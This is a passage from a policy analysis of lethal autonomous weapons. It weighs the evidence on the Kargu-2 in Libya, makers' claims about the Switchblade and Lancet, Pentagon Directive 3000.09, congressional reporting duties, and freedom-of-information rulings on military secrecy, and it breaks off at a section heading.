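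The Panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and made a claim about its programming. But because of the word "or", the passage does not establish which weapon attacked which convoy. The Panel also did not write that any Kargu-2 was out of contact with its operator when it attacked, and a weapon that does not require a link may still have one. The only jamming the passage describes was directed at Haftar's drones.

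It is also unclear what the drones could do without a link. An operator could enter a target's coordinates before launch, in which case a person has chosen the target, or the drone could search an area and choose a target itself. The word "find" suggests the second, but the Panel did not explain in these paragraphs what the software looked for or how.

The Panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", which James Vincent, writing in The Verge in June 2021, took to be casualties among Haftar's forces. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints his article beside the original paragraphs. In the original, the phrase refers to Pantsir air defence systems, which suffered casualties "even when used in a passive electro-optical role". Crews may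 well have died in those vehicles, but the Panel did not say so or identify the weapon that hit the vehicles.

Many accounts, including Bode and Watts's, date the attack to March 2020. The Panel said that Libya's prime minister announced the offensive on March 27, but it gave no date for any strike by a Kargu-2. It held Turkey responsible for the transfer of the drone to Libya, and its list of embargo violations gives May 27 as the date it identified that transfer.

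#### What the press reported

The story reached a wide audience about two months after the report's publication. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that, according to a UN report, at least one drone may have killed people "without any humans consulted prior to the attack". The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* acknowledged that the Panel had not addressed whether anyone died. KPBS (2021) also noted this and quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who had written that "if anyone was killed" it would probably be a historic first. A New York Times article preserved in the AI Incident Database reported that the United Nations declined to comment on the report, which a panel of independent experts had written.

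Most of these outlets wrote "may have". But Live Science hedged only the event, not the attribution, so its readers would still have thought that a UN report explicitly raised the possibility of autonomous killing. Anyone can correct that false belief by reading two paragraphs of the report. Outsiders cannot, however, establish whether a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself in Libya, so a person who believes it did has gone beyond the evidence but is not demonstrably wrong.

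Experts who read the report closely also disagreed. Kallenborn told Vincent that it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the offensive involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn acknowledged that the "Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." McDonald's reading is safer because the Panel described a capability but gave no details of how it was used.

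#### What the maker said

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM denied the story. Its then chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company mostly used its autonomous technology for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. A spokesperson called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified".

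Bode and Watts compared these statements with the company's earlier marketing.

| | Before the UN report | After the UN report |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Autonomous rotary wing attack drone" | "Rotary wing attack drone loitering munition system" |
| Modes | "Both autonomous and manual modes" | An operator fully performs the strike, and autonomy is for navigation only |
| Software | Image processing and "deep learning algorithms" | An "Automatic Target Recognition System", without technical details |

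They judged that STM had most likely changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. The timing and the company's continued mention of target recognition support this judgment, but the evidence is circumstantial. STM says it has upgraded the Kargu-2 since 2018 in response to users' feedback, so the software could have changed as well.

The old marketing and the new denial may also contradict each other less than they seem to. A promotional video from 2018 advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". If that was all STM meant by an autonomous mode, the operator would always have chosen the place to attack, and Güleryüz could be telling the truth. But the same video appears to show the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck, which it then hits. Viewers cannot tell whether anyone approved the attack between the detection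 and the dive.

The company could say what it had designed the Kargu-2 to do, but it was a poor source on events in Libya because other people operated the drones there. The Libyan forces and their Turkish advisers were better placed to know which settings crews had used.

### The Switchblade

AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade drone, has been more consistent in saying that an operator must approve each strike. Its marketing also mentions software for recognising features and objects. Steve Gitlin, then its chief marketing officer, said that once the operator designates a target on the screen, the drone follows the target even if it moves, and steers itself for the final dive.

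In 2020 the company's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, suggested that the Switchblade could in future "select targets autonomously with minimal support" from a human in the loop. Watts and Bode explain that this would help if an enemy jammed the radio link. The technology reporter David Hambling took Nawabi to mean that the drone would find the target and the operator would do little more than confirm it, which would take only a brief burst of communication. Company officials have also made the stronger claim that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today", which Watts repeated to the Lords committee.

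These statements are consistent with the Switchblade needing approval today, but they don't establish how much work it would take to remove that step. "Pretty much exists" could mean that AeroVironment has finished the software and chosen not to install it, which most people would call a latent autonomous function. It could also mean that engineers have tested the parts separately but never combined them, in which case the function might need years of work. Executives also have an interest in making the remaining work sound small, since customers may want to know that the drone will still be useful when jamming gets worse.

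Armed forces have added little to the public record. Watts and Bode note that the Pentagon has released little information about where it used the Switchblade 300. Even the number of drones is uncertain. The catalogue cites an estimate that AeroVironment had made 1,500 by April 2016, but the accompanying report quotes a 2015 Army award notice that credits staff with delivering more than 4,000. Since outsiders cannot establish how many Switchblades existed, they have little chance of learning from the same kinds of source how operators approved each strike.

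### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming is also why terminal guidance matters in Ukraine. With this technique, an operator flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the drone can carry on if it loses the operator's signal during the last part of the flight.

Such a drone attacks without a link to its operator, as the Panel said of the Kargu-2, but a person has selected the target, so it need not be an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. It would come closer to one if it lost the marked truck behind some trees and then locked on to another, or if the operator launched it with only a type of target to look for. An observer on the ground might be unable to tell these cases apart.

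Russian manufacturers' claims are similarly ambiguous. ZALA Aero also makes the Lancet-3, which Russia has used in large numbers in Ukraine since October 2022. According to Bode and Watts, the company has advertised it as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target", but the drone can also send video to an operator, who can inspect the target before the attack. It can reportedly fly to a holding area and find a target with its camera "without human guidance", but this does not establish whether a person then approves the strike.

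Ukrainian officials described full autonomy as still to come. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital transformation minister, called loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine had "not crossed this line yet", and stressed the "yet". Bode and Watts's evidence on Ukraine ends in early 2023, so it cannot show whether either side has crossed the line since.

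Physical evidence from the battlefield can test some of these claims, but each kind has its limits.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | The maker, sensors, warhead and navigation equipment | Which mode the drone was in, and sometimes who launched it |
| Video | The target, the result and perhaps a tracking marker on the screen | Who or what placed the marker, and what happened in unpublished attacks |
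| Software from a captured drone | Whether it can attack without approval, and what it can recognise | Whether the crew used that ability in a particular strike, unless the drone kept a log |

Outsiders have learned a lot about hardware from wreckage. They knew very little about the Shahed-136 before Russia used it in Ukraine. Examining recovered drones helped analysts establish that it flies to preset satellite coordinates and hits fixed targets, and Bode and Watts concluded that it is not a loitering munition. People choose its destination, and evidence from the wreckage could correct any impression that the drone searches a city for victims.

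In Libya, by contrast, a photograph from April 2020 showed the body of a Warmate. WB Group confirmed that the drone was its product, but Bode and Watts could not determine who had operated it, let alone how.

Successful loitering munitions destroy themselves, so investigators mostly find the ones that failed or that defenders brought down. The KUBs photographed in Kyiv in March 2022 were recognisable because they had not exploded. If a drone's autonomous mode fails more often than its manual one, the wreckage will make that mode look more common than it is. Videos have the opposite bias when armies publish only their successes. However, researchers who gathered footage of Lancet strikes found misses as well as hits.

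Software would be the best evidence of capability, because two drones that look identical can run different programs. An analyst who extracted a working copy could check whether the attack command depends on a signal from the operator, and could feed the program images of trucks and people to see how it responds. But a captured drone shows only what was installed on that one. The next batch may have an update, and a crew whose drone has an autonomous mode may never switch it on. Proving how a particular strike was controlled would require a reliable record of the operator's commands, which the army that launched the drone is usually best placed to keep.

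### How far to trust each source

A witness to an earlier House of Lords inquiry, whom Bode and Watts quote, said that arms makers may "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play them down before bodies such as the United Nations. STM's change of wording fits this description, but reassurance may also have become good marketing by July 2021, when the company promised "complete control of the human operators" in a press release about exporting the Kargu.

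Makers may overstate or understate a weapon's autonomy, so the truth does not necessarily lie halfway between a brochure and a denial. A company's statement is more useful as evidence when it goes against what the company would have preferred to say at the time. After the Libya story, STM had good reason to stop mentioning target-recognition software, so its continued references to it are better evidence than its earlier boasts. Promises are weaker evidence. The chief executive of DefendTex, an Australian company, has said that its Drone40 "will never be autonomous", but this describes his intentions, and buyers or later managers may have different ones.

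Other sources have their own biases. Armies at war want to impress their supporters and frighten the enemy. The UN Panel had less reason to exaggerate, but it was investigating arms transfers and relied partly on confidential military sources that readers cannot check. Bode and Watts, who call for a binding treaty, published their report with Article 36, a group that campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons. Evidence that autonomy is already widespread helps their case, but they also reported findings that weaken it, such as the absence of a link between the KUB and its supposed artificial intelligence.

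To fill the gaps in what they could find out, they ask states to publish more about operators' training, as well as the kind of detail about operators' control that Watts requested from Britain. Training material would be particularly useful for the Switchblade or the Kargu-2, because it could show whether crews learn to use a mode that the brochures mention only vaguely.

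## What governments have disclosed

Watts asked Britain to explain how people operate particular weapons. Governments have published a good deal about autonomy in weapons, but most of it covers general policy or the procedure for approving new designs. They have rarely described how people operate a specific, named weapon.

If a navy buys a drone that can search for ships and attack them by itself, the defence ministry could publish its policy, for example that people must exercise judgment over the use of force. It could publish its review procedure, including which officials must approve the drone and what tests it must pass. Or it could describe the operator's work, for example that the operator watches the drone's video, marks a ship and has ten seconds to call off the attack, and that the crew need the captain's permission to switch on the automatic search.

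Of these statements, only the description of the operator's work could correct someone who is wrong about what operators do, because it would no longer be true if crews used the drone differently. The policy and the review procedure could read the same whether the operator approved every attack or none. They are still useful because they give legislators and journalists a standard to hold officials to.

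### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons discloses a lot about procedure. Senior officials must review any weapon that uses autonomy in a new way, once before formal development and again before it enters service. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), lists the officials who must approve the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

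The requirement covers only new uses of autonomy, so an established design such as Phalanx presumably doesn't need this approval. Pentagon lawyers separately check every weapon the department intends to buy.

The United States described the directive's other requirements in its 2018 paper to the GGE, quoting the version then in force. Testers must try a new kind of weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to interfere with it. The more harm an unintended attack could do, the more demanding the tests should be. Testers should also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the designers did not foresee the weapon doing in complicated surroundings. The weapon needs safety devices and protection against tampering, partly to stop unauthorised people from firing it.

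Readers of the directive therefore know what testers must look for, but not what they found in any particular weapon. In Patriot's case, tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, and the Army did not tell even the crews. A member of the public who knew that the Army had tested Patriot thoroughly might have trusted the software more than the results justified.

The requirements for training and interfaces relate more directly to the operator's work. Before a new kind of weapon enters service, senior officials must determine that operators and commanders are trained well enough to understand what its autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface must give operators traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

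The last requirement is relevant to latent autonomous functions because it means that the Pentagon expects some weapons to have functions that crews can turn on and off, and wants crews to know how. But the directive doesn't name any weapons with such functions or explain who may turn them on or off. Someone would need a new drone's manual to find out whether its crew could turn on an automatic attack mode.

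The 2018 paper names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, and explains that these systems can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner aiming by hand. But it leaves out when crews switch the automatic functions on, what they see on their screens and how long they have to object.

The paper also acknowledges that current AI systems are often opaque to their operators. The officials pointed to a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build software that can explain its reasoning. If a crew cannot tell why a weapon proposed a certain target, even a frank account of the crew's work would leave part of the decision unexplained. Public disclosure therefore depends partly on whether engineers have made the weapon understandable to its users.

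### Presentations about real weapons

In 2018 the United States also gave the GGE slide presentations about two existing systems. Watts suggested the April presentation, on C-RAM, as a possible template for Britain. He reports that it explained how the system uses automated and autonomous functions to protect American bases from air attack, and how troops and the system work together in operation.

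The other presentation was *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures* (2018), about finding and attacking sea mines in a single outing. Its stated goal is "to increase understanding" of how autonomy can help when people use it appropriately. The officials wanted to show that autonomy can make weapons better at their intended purpose and save time in an emergency, protecting people from threats that are often deadly and indiscriminate.

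This is close to Watts's reason for wanting disclosure, but he wanted to reduce misunderstanding in general, while the American officials wanted their audience to understand a benefit. The presentation may still be accurate, but a government that discloses to make a case has little reason to dwell on false alarms or confused operators. Watts notes that American statements to the GGE have regularly implied that nobody should stigmatise autonomy in weapons.

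The choice of weapons also limits what the presentations show. A machine that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes an explosive charge, whereas a loitering munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills the passengers. C-RAM fits this contrast less neatly because its gun could hit a friendly aircraft, but its intended targets are rockets and shells rather than people. The presentations show that a government can discuss the operation of a real weapon in front of foreign diplomats, but not that it would be equally willing to discuss a loitering munition such as the Switchblade. Watts and Bode found the operator's role hard to verify for weapons of that type.

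Two years later the United States encouraged other countries to do the same. In *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), a statement to the GGE, it referred delegates to both presentations for specific examples of weapons that incorporate autonomy. It argued that studying existing weapons kept the group's work "grounded in reality rather than speculative scenarios", and that lessons from them could help address concerns about future ones. It also noted that the requirements of the laws of war often depend on how people use a weapon. This is a good reason to describe operators' work as well as hardware.

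The statement welcomed similar presentations from a "growing number" of states and expressed hope for more. It named only one, a Dutch presentation on Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships at close range, much like Phalanx. Its examples of governments explaining a real weapon were therefore all defensive: a gun against rockets, a system against mines and a gun against missiles. A delegate who had learned about autonomy only from these presentations could conclude that armed forces use it only for defence.

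The presentations also had a small audience, because they were meant for diplomats and specialists in Geneva. Someone who reads about a "killer robot" in a newspaper learns little from them unless a journalist finds and explains them. Watts found the C-RAM presentation because he studies such weapons for a living.

### Britain and Australia

Other governments have written more about human involvement in general than about any one weapon. In 2018 the chair of the GGE divided human contact with weapons into four areas: research and development, testing and reviews, deployment and command, and using the weapon or aborting an attack. Britain submitted papers in 2018 and 2020 on human involvement throughout a weapon's life. Australia submitted one in 2019 on what it calls its system of control, the layers of law, testing, training and orders that govern how its forces use weapons.

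The crew of a fast gun exercise most of their control before the shooting starts, so there is good reason for a paper to cover the weapon's whole life, not only the moment of firing.

But the approach is less helpful to someone who wants to know about a real weapon. For example, engineers designed the Phalanx guns on British warships, officials approved them, commanders set rules for them and crews switch them on. All of this would be true whether a crew left the gun in automatic mode for an entire patrol or used that mode for thirty seconds during an attack. A reader could believe everything in a paper about human involvement throughout a weapon's life and still be wrong about which of these happens.

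The same limit applies to JSP 936, the rules that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2024 for developing and using artificial intelligence across the armed forces. An outsider can learn from them what a project team is supposed to do, but not how the crew of a particular weapon divides the work with its software.

British documents mention individual weapons, though often only briefly. A 2017 doctrine publication, since withdrawn, described Phalanx as an "automated" weapon system. According to Watts, the armed forces have ordered an "unspecified number" of Switchblade 300 drones.

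The public record is better for Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition that never entered service, though it mostly covers money and delays. The makers ran demonstration trials in Britain and Sweden between 2008 and 2011. The government called off a planned deployment to Afghanistan in 2012 because of doubts about the drone's reliability, and the ministry's accounts for 2017–18 recorded a £95 million loss from the drone's cancellation. The ministry has to account for what it spends, so taxpayers could learn what the failure cost them. If it had also routinely reported on operators' work, they would have learned who was going to choose the drone's targets.

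The ministry's ethical principles for AI, published in 2022, commit it to something like this. They list what should be as transparent as national security allows, including "what our systems do, how we intend to use them" and the processes for making sure that the results are good. The papers on lifelong involvement and JSP 936 mainly address those processes, rather than capability or intended use.

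### Reports to Congress

A government can also disclose information to legislators without publishing it. Since 2023 Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, to demand more information about Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues describe three duties Congress has imposed on the Pentagon, each in a different year's act.

| Act | When the Pentagon must report | What the defence committees receive |
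|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Within 30 days of changing the directive | A briefing that describes the change and the reasons for it |
| 2025 | Every year until the end of 2029 | A report on lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved or deployed, including any that received a waiver |
| 2026 | Within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements | A written notice naming the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary |

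The annual report on deployments should be the most revealing. The Pentagon has never directly told the public that it is not deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but if it follows the law, members of the defence committees should know whether it is. They may not be free to tell anyone else. A senator cannot use classified information to correct a false claim about a weapon by a minister or a newspaper.

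The main text of a waiver notice, however, must be unclassified, so a committee can share it much more easily. The notice must go to the committees, but it does not have to be published.

Weapons with latent autonomous functions could be left out of these reports, because the Pentagon goes by intended use when it decides which weapons need senior approval. If the Army classed a drone as semi-autonomous on that basis, the drone might never appear in the annual report, even if it could choose its own targets. Congress would then have a list of autonomous weapons that was complete by the Pentagon's definition but omitted the weapons that most concerned Watts.

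Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon must tell the committees how long it expects a waiver to last, but does not have to tell them if it later extends the waiver. If officials granted a six-month waiver and let it run for three years, the extension might not appear in the annual reports either. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

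The public may learn little even about something Congress has ordered. The 2026 act told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1. Three months after the deadline, no public material showed whether the committee existed. The Pentagon had not necessarily broken the law, since the act did not require it to announce the committee.

The duty to explain changes to the directive became more important in June 2026, when a presidential order required the Pentagon to update the directive and review it every year. The deadline for the update was September 3. If the Pentagon met it, the defence committees were entitled to a briefing by October 3. The annual reviews should make such briefings more frequent if they lead to changes.

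### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going well beyond these reports. Its draft would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so the department could no longer abandon it by rewriting its own directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also set criteria for testing and create a central store of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Under the draft, the Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might struggle to do the extra work.

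The committee took most of its text from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, details what such records might contain. Weapons would have to keep target selection data, the logic behind each decision and "human operator actions", in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterwards. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the Pentagon some room to decide that a small, cheap drone cannot carry a recorder.

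A log of when each alert appeared and how the operator responded would give investigators some of the best evidence on whether operators exercise judgment or approve by reflex. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's text mentions target selection data and logic, but not operators' actions. A log without those actions might show why a machine proposed a target, but not how a person responded.

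The repository could also cover mistakes that operators catch in time, which official inquiries miss. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to record breakdowns between operators and machines, as well as cases in which a weapon selected a target contrary to its commander's intent, even if it never attacked. Over several years, analysts could compare the mistakes operators caught with those they missed, and see which interfaces and kinds of training helped.

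Operators would be able to report worries about a weapon's reliability or its screens without fear of punishment. Their reports might include information that a log cannot capture, such as whether crews have stopped paying attention to a particular alarm.

The public would see very little of what Kelly's repository collects. The bill would require the Pentagon to model it on aviation safety reporting where practicable. In civil aviation, NASA publishes pilots' reports after removing their names. But the repository would follow the rules on classified information, and Congress would receive a classified briefing on it at least twice a year. The Pentagon would have to publish its standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together, but outsiders would not see any weapon's test results.

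The House of Representatives' draft was looser. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required the new version to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. After a mistake, such procedures could make it easier to find out who was in charge, though not necessarily how much that person knew at the time.

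The House also wanted rules for software that influences an attack without carrying it out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House draft covered AI used for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. A weapon may need an operator's approval for every strike while other software determines which strikes the operator is asked to approve. Even an honest description of the weapon alone would leave out that software.

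Neither draft became law in its original form. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin considering its bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise that negotiators had based on the texts from the Senate committee and the House. The announcement does not mention autonomous weapons.

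The compromise bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), begins with titles on procurement and research. Their headings include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and requirements for autonomy in uncrewed ships. They also mention a "test and evaluation repository", but this does not appear to be the proposed store of incidents, because the heading links it to a centre that manages testing facilities. The Senate's proposals may still have survived, since rules on target selection records could appear in a later part of the bill. In the 2026 act, Congress put the duty to report waivers in section 1061, far from the sections on procurement and research.

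### Exchange between governments

At the GGE, governments have mostly treated the sharing of information as voluntary. The United States argued in 2018 that countries should exchange their practices rather than turn the best ones into binding rules or new international standards, because new technology might soon make those obsolete. In 2019 the group agreed that a voluntary exchange of good practice on weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons, could be beneficial, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. Even if every state took part, delegates would learn how other countries check their weapons but might learn nothing about how crews operate them.

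The American worry about obsolete rules has some merit, since an international standard that specified which buttons an operator must press would become outdated. The worry applies less to a duty to report, because a government could describe how its crews use a weapon today and revise the description after the next software update, just as Patriot's crews had to learn new procedures after 2003.

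The United States suggested in 2020 that the GGE compile examples of ways these technologies could reduce the danger to civilians. Its list included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, and more accurate estimates of what a weapon will hit. It also included automating the identification, selection and engagement of targets, on the grounds that machines may be faster and more precise. Such a catalogue could correct the belief that autonomy always makes weapons less discriminating, but because it would include only benefits, it might give readers too favourable a picture. The incident repository in Kelly's bill would record failures, but most of that information would stay within the Pentagon.

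Voluntary exchange of good practice also lets each government choose which weapons it discusses. The Netherlands chose to explain Goalkeeper, but Turkey would not have to answer if other delegates asked how Turkish-supplied crews used the Kargu-2 in Libya.

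## What governments withhold, and how they could disclose more within security limits

Governments have some good reasons for not explaining how crews use a weapon. An enemy could exploit the details, the orders may be secret, the manufacturer may own the design, and uncertainty may deter an attack. But each reason justifies withholding some facts much better than others.

Under freedom of information laws in Britain and the United States, officials who refuse to release a document must name the exemption they rely on. The exemptions correspond roughly to the reasons for secrecy. A requester can challenge a refusal before the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and then a tribunal in Britain, or before a federal court in the United States.

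| Reason for secrecy | British exemption | US exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the armed forces or national security | Sections 24 and 26 | Exemption 1 (classified information) or 3 (information that another statute protects) |
| Harm to relations with allies | Section 27 | Exemption 1 |
| Links to intelligence agencies or special forces | Section 23 | Exemption 1 or 3 |
| Company secrets | Sections 41 and 43 | Exemption 4 |

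Under section 26, for example, officials must weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest in it. Section 23 has no such test, so if British special forces used a loitering munition, the ministry could withhold even harmless information about that use.

### Details an enemy could exploit

An air defence system classifies an object partly by its speed and flight path. An enemy who knew the exact thresholds could build a missile that stays just outside them, or fly it so that it resembles an airliner. The public does not need those numbers to understand what the crew does.

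It is less clear whether governments can safely disclose how long a crew has to object. In the earlier example of a gun defending a base, doubling the projectile's speed left no time for human approval, so an enemy who knew the exact figures could choose a weapon and launch point that left the crew no time to object. But the enemy knows how fast its own missiles fly and can already estimate whether a crew has seconds or minutes. A ministry could tell the public which it is with little risk to security.

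Dependence on a data link is the hardest case. Enemies already know that video-guided drones need a radio link, which is why they jam it. They would also like to know whether a particular drone circles, flies home, or carries on and attacks when the link fails. The public needs the same information to judge whether the drone has a latent autonomous function. If the Pentagon confirmed that a named drone follows the department's general rule against selecting new targets after losing contact, it would also tell the enemy that jamming works if it starts before the operator picks a target.

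Britain's First-tier Tribunal examined the argument about enemies in detail in *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024). In October 2018 Gibbons, who was interested in drone strikes, asked for the 2015 edition of Britain's targeting policy. The Ministry of Defence refused to release any of it. A year later, while the regulator was investigating his complaint, the ministry gave him a copy with parts blacked out. He pursued the rest and lost in January 2024.

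The judges read the withheld passages and questioned a ministry witness in a closed session. They found that the passages described tactics and procedures and included detailed templates for carrying out operations. An enemy who read this material could better predict what British forces would do, and use that to avoid or attack them. The judges accepted that disclosure would put lives at risk. The 2015 edition was out of date, but this did not help Gibbons because the current one was much the same in substance. Waiting a few years to release a document may therefore not remove the risk if the weapon's procedures hardly change.

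The witness said that the ministry had left the key principles unredacted and that the document was about "the how". Watts is asking for some of the how, so the decision counts somewhat against him. But the judges were ruling on operational templates, and a statement that only a ship's captain may authorise automatic fire would be far less detailed. They also gave the ministry's witness significant weight because the government is better placed to assess the consequences of disclosure. They heard some evidence without Gibbons present, so he could not answer it. The regulator had earlier found in favour of secrecy only "by a relatively narrow margin". The ministry eventually released a redacted copy, which showed that its original refusal had gone too far.

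### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are less secret than people often assume. Britain has released a redacted version of its general manual on them. In *Ministry of Defence* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) let the ministry keep all its redactions to the latest edition except one, in a single paragraph. When the person who had requested that edition also asked for part of an older one, the ministry voluntarily released the matching passage, but only after a nine-month internal review, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025).

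Releasing only part of a document can create new confusion. The requester noticed that a diagram about authority to use offensive force had the letters "PM" in the 2017 edition but apparently "PGM" in a later one. He took PM to mean the Prime Minister and suspected that the authority had passed to somebody else. But PGM commonly stands for "precision-guided munition" in military writing, so the letters may have nothing to do with who gives permission. The regulator checked the redacted passages and found nothing that would help the requester. A short glossary might have settled the question without revealing anything about operations.

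Serving and retired officers from four countries have also explained such rules in public, in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a general guide produced for an institute of humanitarian law. Ministers sometimes announce specific changes too. Forces News' *Turning the tide* reported that John Healey, the British defence secretary, had announced new rules so that the Royal Navy could monitor and track Russian warships slightly differently. He presumably made the change public so that Russia would hear about it.

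A navy could disclose that its crews are allowed to switch a gun to automatic mode only when they expect a missile attack, while keeping secret what intelligence would lead them to expect one.

### Makers and allies

Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in protecting their source code and sensor designs. The ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2016) concerned a request about who owned the intellectual property in Watchkeeper, a British surveillance drone. The ministry refused the request, citing defence, commercial interests and confidentiality. The regulator upheld the refusal on defence grounds, so the decision does not establish how far a manufacturer's rights alone would have justified it.

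These rights have less to do with the crew's work. An army writes its own orders, and makers often advertise a weapon's modes. The layout of a control screen might be a borderline case, but a government could settle that in advance with a contract term that lets it describe how operators use the weapon.

Allies may be a bigger obstacle. Britain's targeting policy included American material, and the ministry's witness told the First-tier Tribunal that the United States wanted that material redacted, even though it knew of the American documents Gibbons had found. In February 2026 the regulator let the ministry withhold NATO's current targeting directive to protect relations with the alliance (ICO, 2026). The Phalanx and the Switchblade are American products, so Britain may have to consult Washington before describing them in detail, but it has less reason to ask permission to describe the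 orders it gives its own sailors.

### Ambiguity as a deterrent

An enemy who does not know whether jamming will stop a drone has to prepare for one that keeps attacking after losing its link to the operator. This uncertainty is a military benefit, but it conflicts with public understanding, because a ministry cannot tell its citizens what a drone can do without also telling the enemy.

The argument that uncertainty deters attackers works better for some weapons than others. Phalanx's automatic mode is already well known to people who follow the subject, and a gun that reacts immediately may discourage an attacker more than one whose crew might hesitate. Ambiguity about automatic fire can also be dangerous, because the pilots of friendly and neutral aircraft need to know when to keep their distance. The benefit of uncertainty is hard to measure, since nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

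### Requests about autonomous weapons

No regulator or court in either country seems to have decided how much a government must disclose about how crews operate an autonomous weapon. The closest British information request concerned three air defence missile systems, Sky Sabre, Sea Ceptor and Land Ceptor. *Ministry of Defence (Central Government)* (2021) records only that the ministry had not answered the request on time and that the regulator gave it 35 days to respond.

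The closest American case concerns Project Maven, a military AI project rather than a weapon. The journalist Sam Biddle asked for records about its use of Google's technology, and the Pentagon withheld all of the roughly 5,000 pages it found, citing a statute that protects information about vulnerabilities in the department's critical infrastructure. The official reason, given by Hershman (2018) in *Determination of the Chief Management Officer*, was that an adversary could use the information to identify capabilities and weaknesses in the Pentagon's approach to AI. The material she listed as protected included training data and source code, as well as manuals, test results and user interfaces, so it would cover much of what Watts wants to know about how people and machines divide the work.

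In September 2024, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this justification inadequate in *Sam Biddle v. Department of Defense*. He pointed out that an "approach" to developing AI is not usually considered infrastructure, and that the statute protects vulnerabilities rather than capabilities. The Pentagon had also spent only two sentences explaining why it could not release any part of the documents. The judge rejected both sides' motions and, instead of ordering the documents' release, let the Pentagon try again with a fuller explanation. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, had told The Intercept (2019) that using this exemption for everything was "the path of least resistance", because it spares an agency a long and expensive review.

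Officials can sometimes refuse to say whether they hold any information on a subject. In May 2026 the British regulator accepted such a refusal, on grounds of international relations, in response to a question about anti-drone technology at American air bases in Britain, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026). Someone asking how crews operate that technology would not even learn whether it was there. Such a refusal is harder to maintain once officials have revealed the fact. In *Memo Opinion* (2020), a US court held that the Pentagon could no longer refuse to confirm or deny the existence of updated rules for lethal strikes abroad, because one of its own reports appeared to have confirmed them.

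Reviews of past attacks would be especially useful to disclose, since they could show what operators did. After a 2018 drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter, the journalist Nick Turse requested the military's review. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Special Operations Command found three documents and blacked out all of one as classified.

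Governments can also stop releasing information that they used to provide. The campaign group Drone Wars had obtained data on British drone operations through earlier freedom of information requests. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence withheld some of the statistics the group requested on Reaper drone and Typhoon jet missions, citing security bodies and national security among other grounds, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2023). Drone Wars' *MoD abruptly ends responding to FoI requests on UK drone operations* (2023) said neither the ministry nor the ICO had explained what had changed. The group guessed that Britain was now more worried about war with other powerful states, or that intelligence agencies or special forces were directing more of the missions.

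### The Lords committee and the government's reply

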